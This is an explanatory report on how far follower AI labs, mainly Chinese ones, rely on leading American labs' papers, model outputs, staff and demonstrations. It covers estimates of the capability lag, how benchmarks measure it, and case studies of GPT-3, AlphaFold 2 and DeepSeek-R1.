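# How far follower AI labs depend on the leaders' research, outputs and demonstrations

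## What does it mean for one AI lab to depend on another?

Large language models write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Dozens of companies build them, but only a few are leaders, meaning that their best model is at or near the frontier, the highest ability anyone has reached. A follower is a company that reaches a given ability after a leader has shown it, and the delay is called the lag. For some years the lag has been a matter of months, even though many followers have far fewer chips and far less money. One explanation is that followers get much of what they need from the leaders' papers, their models' answers and their former employees. If that is right, a rule or agreement that slowed a few leading firms would slow the whole field, but otherwise the followers would carry on and might pass them.

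### How a model is made

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, developers feed the model trillions of words from the internet and elsewhere. The model predicts the next piece of text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly. This repeats on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue any text but is a poor assistant, so developers follow pre-training with post-training. They train the model further on hand-written examples of good answers and on ratings of competing answers. Then they use reinforcement learning (RL), in which they have the model attempt tasks with a checkable result, such as repairing a faulty program until the tests pass, and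 adjust the weights towards whatever scored well.

Both stages use compute, meaning chips and the time they run. RL now uses a lot of it, because a model learning to work on software has to make many attempts in real or simulated programming environments. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), concludes that a lab still needs chips even if it finds a cheaper way to pre-train.

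Before a company commits to a large training run, it trains many smaller models and compares them to decide on the data, the model design and the scoring. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that more compute allows more experiments, which turn up better methods. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a secret about method often fits in a few sentences, perhaps one. A result that took a great deal of compute to find can therefore be very easy to pass on, unlike the compute itself.

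AI companies mostly sell access to their finished models and keep the models themselves. A customer sends a question through a paid application programming interface (API), the company runs the model on its own computers, and the customer receives the output but never sees the weights. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights probably fill a file of several terabytes. A thief who got that file would have the model's abilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into building it. Some companies publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

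### Who leads and who follows in late 2026

Three American companies lead the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, as 祁 reports it in early December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both score 62. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47. Part of that gap is new, because Artificial Analysis introduced harder software and science tasks in late October. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old tests.

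Besides Moonshot, the main Chinese followers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), Zhipu (GLM), MiniMax and ByteDance. Mehran Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts the three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens of Chinese labs, so the most important follower can change within months. Labs outside China can also be followers, but most of the argument about dependence concerns China because that is where the policy stakes lie.

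### Six channels

A leader's work can reach a follower by six routes.

- Papers. In 2015 Google researchers published the original method of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Anyone could use it from then on.
- Outputs. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Reuters describes the case in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).
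- People. Yao Shunyu, once a researcher at OpenAI, is now chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.
- Leaks and theft. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how the company develops its technology. Toner, who recounts the case, names no lab that received them.
- Weights. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, presented its Composer 2 model as its own work. It had in fact fine-tuned (trained a little further) Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, as Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, relates.
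- The demonstration itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners only. Other labs had no official access, but from then on they knew that a model could find software vulnerabilities and chain them together unaided.

In Cursor's case, the weights went from a Chinese lab to an American one. That direction is typical for weights, because the leaders don't release those of their best models.

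This list leaves out chips because relying on them means depending on a chipmaker rather than on another AI lab. American commentators often do count them. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026, on the forum LessWrong) divides Chinese ability into a homegrown part and a "US-derived" part, which includes smuggled chips alongside distillation, espionage, returning staff, purchased RL environments and help from American models in doing research. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* calls DeepSeek extraordinarily dependent on American technology and lists allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips first. That may well be true, but slowing Anthropic or OpenAI would not take any chips away from DeepSeek.

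### Three strengths of dependence

A follower may use all six channels without needing them. If it lost access to them, the effect would depend on how copying had helped it.

Copying may only save the follower money. Anthropic says distillation gives Chinese labs near-frontier ability "at a fraction of the cost", and cites a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that spares labs the expense of building their own data pipelines. If money is all a lab saves, it could do the work itself, and without the leaders it would spend more but its models would keep improving.

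Copying may also save time. Toner told the senators that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building a model, though it cannot steal a model wholesale. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, describes a Chinese plan in which smuggled chips and stolen advances keep the gap at one or two years instead of four or five. His figures combine the effects of chips and ideas, so they don't show how much time copying alone saves. A lab that copies to save time would slow down, but not stop, if it could no longer copy.

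In the last case, the follower cannot advance without copying, because it has lost the ability to find the next step or never built it. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on stronger providers' breakthroughs. This is the only case in which the follower would stop advancing if the leader did, and even then it would first use up whatever the leader had already released.

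In practice, saving money also saves time for a lab that is short of chips, because any compute it uses to make training data it once collected from a leader's model is unavailable for experiments. Chinese labs are in that position. At a summit in Beijing, their executives estimated that American computing infrastructure is 10 to 100 times larger than their own and said that the shortage forces them to concentrate on current projects, The Decoder reports. So evidence that a lab copies to save money does not settle whether it would progress as fast without copying.

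### The argument for braking only the leaders

The claim that slowing the leaders would slow everyone can be put in four steps.

1. Followers advance mainly by copying.
2. What they copy comes from the leaders' continuing work.
3. Followers could not quickly replace it with work of their own.
4. So a brake on the leaders slows the followers.

The word "continuing" matters in the second premise because papers already published, answers already collected and weights already downloaded would remain available after a brake, and a follower could use them for a while.

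American officials have supported the first premise. One told Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that a House committee unanimously passed a bill in April 2026 to identify, punish and deter the practice. The opposite worry, that China would take the lead if America slowed, often comes up when someone proposes regulation. Alexander names the White House adviser David Sacks among those who warn against safety rules on these grounds, and Graylin quotes the Silicon Valley version as "if we slow down, China won't".

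The August 2026 essay *America First* discussed the two claims together and noted that the same people sometimes make both. It argued that if Chinese progress is tied to American progress, pacing American models alone might slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. The evidence was thin, consisting of a few social media posts and researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what had gone into Moonshot's Kimi K3. The essay called its argument speculation, credited Chinese labs with techniques that American labs have since adopted, and asked for a statistic on the share of each non-American release that derives from the public abilities of American models.

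Both claims can be true, though. Suppose a follower could advance at half the leader's former speed using only its own research. Slowing the leader would slow that follower, as in step 4, but the follower would still overtake a leader that stopped completely. Only the strongest kind of dependence rules this out. How much the leader slows matters as much as how much the follower copies.

Anthropic's paper is the fullest case of one organisation claiming both that Chinese labs depend on American ones and that they could overtake them. It attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in the export controls on chips, and distillation. It also warns that without action Chinese firms could end up "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", although its detailed scenario later leaves them a few months behind. Compute connects the two claims. Anthropic argues that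 China would have had all the ingredients to match or surpass American AI if Washington had not limited the sale of chips. On this account, copying makes up for missing chips and a Chinese lab with enough chips could manage without it, so the dependence lasts only as long as the export controls do.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved towards slowing down but still worries about authoritarian states getting ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that coordinated pacing could give safety work more time without sacrificing the American lead. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected an outright pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first, and wanted to keep restrictions on chips. He also conceded that a company being ahead "accelerates the field". This comes close to the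 second premise, though he was writing about the industry in general, not China.

One can also favour pacing without relying on the argument. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, Avi Parrack calls the American lead functionally illusory if China can gain the same capabilities overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying secrets. He thinks the United States has room to pace even if no follower stops, because it has about nine times China's AI compute, and he wants to use the time to secure the labs.

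### Where critics attack it

Most of the criticism is of the first premise. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs follow so fast, and adds that public information does not show how much it contributes. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan described labs that respond to the chip shortage with both distillation and their own efficiency work, such as storing weights in less precise numbers so that a model runs on less hardware.

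Graylin, writing for the Asia Society, goes further and finds it hard to justify the claim that most Chinese advances come from theft or distillation. He notes that researchers in China now publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and that about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. He adds that most labs distil one another, American ones included. These figures are evidence that China could do the research, which bears on the third premise more than on the first. They do not show what went into any particular model, and a researcher born and educated in China may well work in California. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, lists Chinese labs' dependence on distillation among Anthropic's unfounded assumptions. His rebuttal is a footnote about the harm a crackdown could do and about Anthropic's own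 settlement over pirated books, and neither point addresses how much Chinese labs depend on distillation.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, disputes the view that China is merely a fast follower. It argues that China leads in electric cars, solar panels and 5G, and that DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng has said he believes in superintelligence, which would be odd if he were content to come second. The reply also denies that espionage or stolen weights currently drive Chinese innovation, but this does not rule out dependence on the leaders' outputs and papers. Its claim that a true breakthrough in an American lab would not stay secret for years supports the fast-follower view, since it means the leaders' discoveries reach the followers whether or not the leaders want them to.

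Fewer people have questioned the second premise, though it may be the weaker one. According to industry talk in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, DeepSeek releases a strong base model and other Chinese labs close the remaining distance in post-training, so a good part of what those labs copy comes from another follower. Jingyue Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers also build products on Chinese open models. And only part of what happens inside a leading lab reaches outsiders. *America First* points out that companies could release new abilities more slowly while their internal progress hardly slowed. 祁 sees something like this already under way, as American firms block distillation while using their best models to build the next ones. In that case followers would lose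 what they draw from the leaders, and the leaders' research would not slow at all.

The evidence on the third premise is mostly opinion. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, in an article from the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, predicts that heavier American pressure would turn a chase after closed American models into a contest built around open-source ones. The followers would then have a replacement ready. Some in the Chinese industry are less confident. Justin Lin, speaking as head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of any Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20 percent, The Decoder reports, while Yao at Tencent thought three to five years a realistic time to catch up. Both were making forecasts about leaders that keep advancing, and a lab with little hope of overtaking them might still pass a leader that had stopped.

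## How far behind the leaders are the followers?

Published estimates for 2026 range from no gap to about nine months. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the end of the American advantage. Four months later, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. The estimates differ mostly because people measure different things and count from different dates.

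### How testers measure a lag

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, stops distinguishing the best models once they get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). When the same models have taken two benchmarks, Epoch can work out which is harder. These overlaps link all 41, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be compared even if they took none of the same tests.

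The method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. As the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*, and each model has one ability *c*. The expected score is then

1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets half marks, and a steep slope means that a little more ability raises the score a lot. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the recorded scores. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 (March 2023) has an ability of about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) 159.

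Epoch AI measures the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model on each day and counting back to the last time the leading American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal.

On the Arena website, people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer, and the site computes ratings from the wins, much as in chess. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Stanford's figures for the gap between American and Chinese models. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the Chinese Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points. On the usual chess scale, a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent for a 300-point lead.

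Stanford also expresses the 39 points as 2.7 percent, which means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent, but neither this figure nor Bloomberg's can be converted into months.

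The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British AI Security Institute (AISI), both government bodies, also test followers' new models to find which older leading model each most resembles. CAISI judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of six months.

### Looking back and looking forward

All these lags measure the time since the leader reached the ability the follower has now. Another measure is how long the follower will take to reach the ability the leader has now. The two measures are very different for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026.

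scaling01 computed a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3, with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That fell between GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March. Looking back, then, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

The forward estimate is of when Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April and which scaling01 scored at about 161. K3 scored 5.5 points lower. Moonshot's models had been gaining about 14 points a year. If that trend continued, they would reach 161 in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview appeared. The trend for the best Chinese models from all companies reaches 161 in March 2027, a lag of 11 months.

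The two lags would be equal if leader and follower always advanced at the same speed. On scaling01's fit, Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, so the forward lag is longer. The forward lag is a forecast that extends a trend from years in which the leaders kept publishing and releasing, so it doesn't show how long catching up would take if they stopped.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. scaling01 cites a trend in which the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a follower six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader's.

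### The record since 2023

By Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The delays have ranged from four months to 14. The longest was the first, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024. Epoch's data run to December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet matched OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier.

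The gap in points narrowed, then widened. In September 2023, Alibaba's Qwen-14B was 13 or 14 points below GPT-4 on Epoch AI's scores. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 came within three or four points of OpenAI's o1. By the end of 2025, the gap between the best American and Chinese models had widened to eight or nine points.

Part of this movement comes from the timing of releases. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3* that Chinese labs appear to fall a day further behind each day they don't release a model, then appear to catch up when they do. DeepSeek's R1 came out shortly before a run of American releases, when the comparison most favored it. Mowshowitz estimates that DeepSeek was really about eight months behind at the time, although R1 had matched some key features sooner.

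### Kimi K3 and after

K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, by scaling01's count. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index, about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to the firm's *Kimi K3* (2026). The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 was also the first Chinese model to lead Arena's front-end coding ratings, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. The Axios headline was based on Arena's ratings.

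The two government institutes got a different result when they tested K3's ability to attack computer systems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In the first, the model must turn 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent, but never ran its own code on the target. The strongest American models did that in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In the second test, the model must complete 32 steps to take full control of a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

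The institutes published scores without converting them into months. In Froman's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations reads the result as "likely closer to six months behind" and puts the overall gap at six to eight months. Mowshowitz's median guess for the overall gap was six months, with a minimum of four. K3's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, so K3 was about as good as one should have expected from the next large Chinese model.

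The measured lag depends as much on the test as on the model. DeepSeek wrote that its V4 model trailed the frontier by about three to six months, the Council on Foreign Relations reports, while CAISI found a lag of about eight months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested V4 and GLM-5.2 on 70 short cyber tasks and a simulated network, and both models lagged further on the network. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates from Artificial Analysis scores that GLM-5.2 is 3.4 months behind. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 at 51 points, when Fable 5 already had 60.

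| Follower's model (2026) | Who measured | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | DeepSeek | own assessment | 3–6 |
| | AISI | short cyber tasks | 5 |
| | AISI | simulated network | more than 7 |
| | CAISI | overall ability | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| | CAISI | cyber | 4 |
| | AISI | simulated network | just under 7 |
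| | CAISI | overall ability | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| | scaling01 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| | McGuire, from the joint test | cyber | about 6 |

Later results vary just as widely. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes Zhipu's next model as matching the leading public American models despite its small size. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the same model 6 to 7 months behind in cyber ability. By early December, the best Chinese model ranked twelfth on the Artificial Analysis index, after Artificial Analysis had made its tests harder.

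### Open-weight models and Western followers

Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones don't, so the gap between open and closed models is largely the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by about three months on average up to October 2025. For January to May 2026 the lag was four months, or eight index points.

Epoch AI's estimate that open models are four months behind uses a lenient test for catching up. Epoch recomputed its index many times on random resamplings of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. When the analysts required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. On AISI's short tasks and network attacks, the open models of spring 2026 were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for those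 of January to September 2025. In Epoch's test of furniture assembly from photographs, open models were about seven months behind.

No comparable study covers Western followers, but Epoch's scores allow a rough comparison. Medium 3, from the French company Mistral, scored about 135 in May 2025, with a wide margin of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached that level in October 2024. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, was five to ten months behind. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 two months before. xAI's Grok 4 matched o3 in July 2025, when o3 was still at the frontier. Mowshowitz placed K3 ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Epoch's May scores were closer to a tie, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a point above K3 and Muse Spark just below it.

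### Why the scores mislead

Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble public benchmarks, so scores on those tests rise faster than general ability. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate of how far open models lag is probably too low, since open models tend to do worse on private tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Such comparisons can be unreliable because testers often run open models on other companies' servers, which may serve a degraded version, though the post argues that the main private testers take care to avoid this.

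Moonshot ran all its published benchmarks of K3 at the model's maximum effort setting, which makes it slow and expensive. On a private test of office work, though, Artificial Analysis scored K3 second only to Fable 5, with 1,543 points to 1,574. Moonshot could not have trained on those tasks, so K3's strength there must be real, but it cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

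Average scores also hide how uneven a model's abilities are. K3 led in front-end coding but solved only about 39 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, where some OpenAI and Anthropic models were near 90 percent. It also trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on that benchmark. The Artificial Analysis index puts K3 less than two months behind, probably because 58 percent of the index's weight, by scaling01's estimate, goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese labs are strongest.

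Comparisons may leave out the leaders' best models, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and selected partners got it in April. In June the public got Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. A follower that reaches this level at the end of December will be ten months behind counting from February, nearly nine from April, or under seven from June, though Anthropic's February version may not have been the finished model. Other errors make the gap look larger. AISI thinks its tests slightly underrate open models because its staff did not tune their setup to get the most out of them.

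### What a steady lag cannot prove

After Chinese labs passed GPT-4, most estimates of their lag stayed between three and eight months. Copying would produce a steady lag like this, because a lab that needs half a year to reproduce each new model stays half a year behind, however fast the leader moves.

A follower can stay a constant time behind the leader without copying anything. Suppose ability depends only on compute, every lab's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and the leader has *k* times as much as the follower. The follower is then always ln *k* / ln *g* years behind. If compute quadruples every year, a follower with half the leader's compute stays six months behind.

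The real ratio is larger. Parrack estimates a ninefold American advantage, for which the same calculation gives a lag of 19 months. That is well above the observed lag, so something other than compute must be helping the followers, and better methods are an obvious candidate. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with little more than a quarter of GPT-4's compute, yet the model scores 148 to GPT-4's 126. Moonshot may have learned the methods behind that gain from the leaders, worked them out itself or taken them from other Chinese labs, and the lag would look the same in each case.

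scaling01 noticed that since about August to October 2025, Chinese labs have gained faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. If the Chinese labs were simply copying, their curve should match the leaders' some months later, but it is steeper. Besides distillation, scaling01 suggests this could be because catching up is easier than leading, the index rewards skills that reinforcement learning improves quickly, the comparison singles out the two fastest Chinese labs, or those labs were lucky.

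## How quickly is a breakthrough reproduced once others know it is possible?

Since 2020, followers have taken from a few months to two years to reproduce a breakthrough. The slow ones mostly had enough information, but lacked compute or had not yet decided to try. A lag that stays steady for years could come from copying or from a shortage of compute. The causes are easier to separate for a single breakthrough, because there is a date when rivals learned that it worked, a record of what else they knew, and often a date when one of them reproduced it. If rivals learn only that something works, and not how, the leader has given them a feasibility demonstration.

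### What a rival learns from a bare demonstration

Most research ideas fail, and a lab working on a new ability cannot tell whether it is close to success or wasting its money. A rival's success removes that doubt. If the rival reveals roughly how much compute it used, others know not to give up when small trials fail. Any hint about the method lets them drop some lines of work. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that several athletes broke soon after the first one did.

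Suppose a lab has ten candidate approaches to some new ability. Testing one costs $5 million, and each has a 5 percent chance of working, independently of the others. The lab tests them one at a time and stops at the first success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The expected number of tests is (1 − 0.95^10) / 0.05, or about 8. The lab would therefore spend an average of about $40 million for a 40 percent chance of success.

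Now a rival announces that it has succeeded with one of the ten, without naming it. The lab can forget the case in which it pays for all ten tests and has nothing to show for them. That case had a 60 percent chance and weighed heavily on the earlier average. If *m* is the expected number of tests when something does work, then

8.03 = 0.599 × 10 + 0.401 × *m*,

which gives *m* ≈ 5.1, or $25 million. If the rival also mentions a detail that fits only three of the ten approaches, the same calculation gives two tests and $10 million.

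| What the lab knows | Chance of success | Expected tests | Expected cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 8.0 | $40 million | $100 million |
| One of the ten worked for a rival | 100% | 5.1 | $25 million | $25 million |
| One of a particular three worked | 100% | 2.0 | $10 million | $10 million |

The announcement can also change whether the lab tries. If success is worth $80 million, each blind test costs $5 million and returns $4 million on average, so a sensible lab stays out. After the announcement, it can expect to spend $25 million for something worth $80 million. If the leaders stopped, followers would keep every demonstration already made, but for each new step they would be in the situation shown in the top row of the table.

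The news saves the most time for a lab that is short of chips. If each test takes two months, a lab that runs five tests one at a time needs ten months, while a lab with ten times the chips can test all ten approaches at once and finish in two. The news can also lead a lab to spend $50 million and find nothing, if the rival used an eleventh approach that the lab never thought of. The example leaves out the cost of training the final model at full size, which the lab has to pay whatever it knows.

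### GPT-3

OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3's method in May 2020. It let customers use the model but did not release the weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Ben Cottier, Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces what happened next through case studies of nine models.

DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 was published. Meta was the first company to set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeed, and it took 23 months to publish OPT-175B. Google's other researchers needed about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, although they had the staff, data and chips all along. Cottier concludes that DeepMind and Google had lacked only the insight that such models would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. Cottier also judges that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up its imitators more than anything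 else, including donated compute and free training software.

DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 came out. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told Cottier that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Cottier guesses that without OpenAI's papers, another lab would have built a model with GPT-3's abilities, or discovered the scaling laws behind it (formulas that predict how much a model gains from more compute), about six months later, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months. This guess is one of the few attempts to estimate how much time a leader's disclosure saved other labs.

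Cottier estimates that Meta's replication took 78 days, compared with 92 for OpenAI's original project, so it accounts for less than three of the 23 months. The final training run cost Meta $1.7 million and OpenAI $12 million. Meta spent less mainly because its newer chips were up to six times as efficient.

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried and failed to replicate GPT-3. Its members had the published paper and chips donated by a cloud company. The model they finished in early 2022 had 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, was trained with about a third of the compute, and performed worse. Across Cottier's cases, compute was the main obstacle and engineering experience the second. The two can partly replace each other. With a compute budget of $2 million, only the top three to seven labs had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3, while with $10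 million, about four people with two years' combined experience could have done it.

### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is a better test of how much a demonstration helps followers, because DeepMind withheld the full method for months. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, which biologists try to predict from the order of the molecules. Every two years they compare methods in a blind assessment called CASP. In late 2020 AlphaFold 2 outperformed every other entry by a wide margin. DeepMind outlined its method at the CASP meeting and published its paper on 15 July 2021. On the same day, a mostly academic team led from the University of Washington published its own system, RoseTTAFold.

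Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list what they had learned from the meeting. AlphaFold 2 started from the raw sequences of related proteins instead of statistics computed from them. It used attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of its input directly. It passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances, then refined the positions of the atoms. DeepMind trained all these parts together as one network.

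The Washington team tried different combinations of these ideas and many ways of connecting them. A network with two tracks, for sequence and distances, already did considerably better than the team's previous system. The team then added a third track, for positions in space, which exchanged information with the other two throughout. By their account, AlphaFold 2 worked on positions only after it had finished with sequence and distances, so this design was their own.

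RoseTTAFold did not quite match AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Epoch AI estimates from the published chart that RoseTTAFold averaged about 80 percent on a standard measure of how closely predicted shapes resemble the true ones, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch also estimates that the academics used 1.4 × 10^21 arithmetic operations for training, about half of DeepMind's total. Baek and colleagues suspected that their limited hardware was one reason for the lower accuracy. DeepMind had also used several chips for days to make a single prediction, whereas RoseTTAFold's network needed about ten minutes on one chip.

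Seven months is quick, but this team had come second in the same assessment, so it already had the expertise. DeepMind's outline also gave the team much more than the knowledge that the problem could be solved. In the terms of the worked example, the outline had already narrowed down most of the list of approaches, but the Washington researchers still had to search for the right way to combine the pieces.

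### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. On AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o.

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1's reasoning with large-scale RL. It published charts in which accuracy rose smoothly with more RL and more time to think, so rivals knew that spending more on the approach would improve results. It published several reasoning traces as examples but showed customers only summaries, citing competitive advantage as one reason. It gave few details of the training. A week later, CSET, the Georgetown center that Toner runs, wrote that observers thought OpenAI had used step-by-step examples produced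 by people.

DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024 and released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1. R1 scored 80 percent on AIME. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 72 percent, compared with 78 percent for o1. The companies ran these tests themselves. On Epoch's broader index, R1 was a few points behind o1.

OpenAI's announcement narrowed the search for a method, but DeepSeek still had to experiment. It tried scoring each step of the model's reasoning, and also a tree search like those in Go programs, but got neither to work well at scale. It found that a pre-trained model could learn to reason from RL alone, with rewards for correct final answers and no human examples. DeepSeek used its own RL algorithm, which it had published seven months before o1 appeared. The four months therefore measure how long a lab needed when it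 already had a strong base model and a suitable method, and exclude the years it spent developing both.

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute. The tenfold gap therefore compares the base models and does not show how much compute DeepSeek needed to reproduce o1's reasoning.

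Other labs also followed within months. Epoch has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If that is true, a lab with plenty of compute and experienced staff needed little more than the announcement. Epoch also says OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so followers' full lag behind OpenAI would be longer than the time any of them spent on the work.

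### Slower cases in 2025 and 2026

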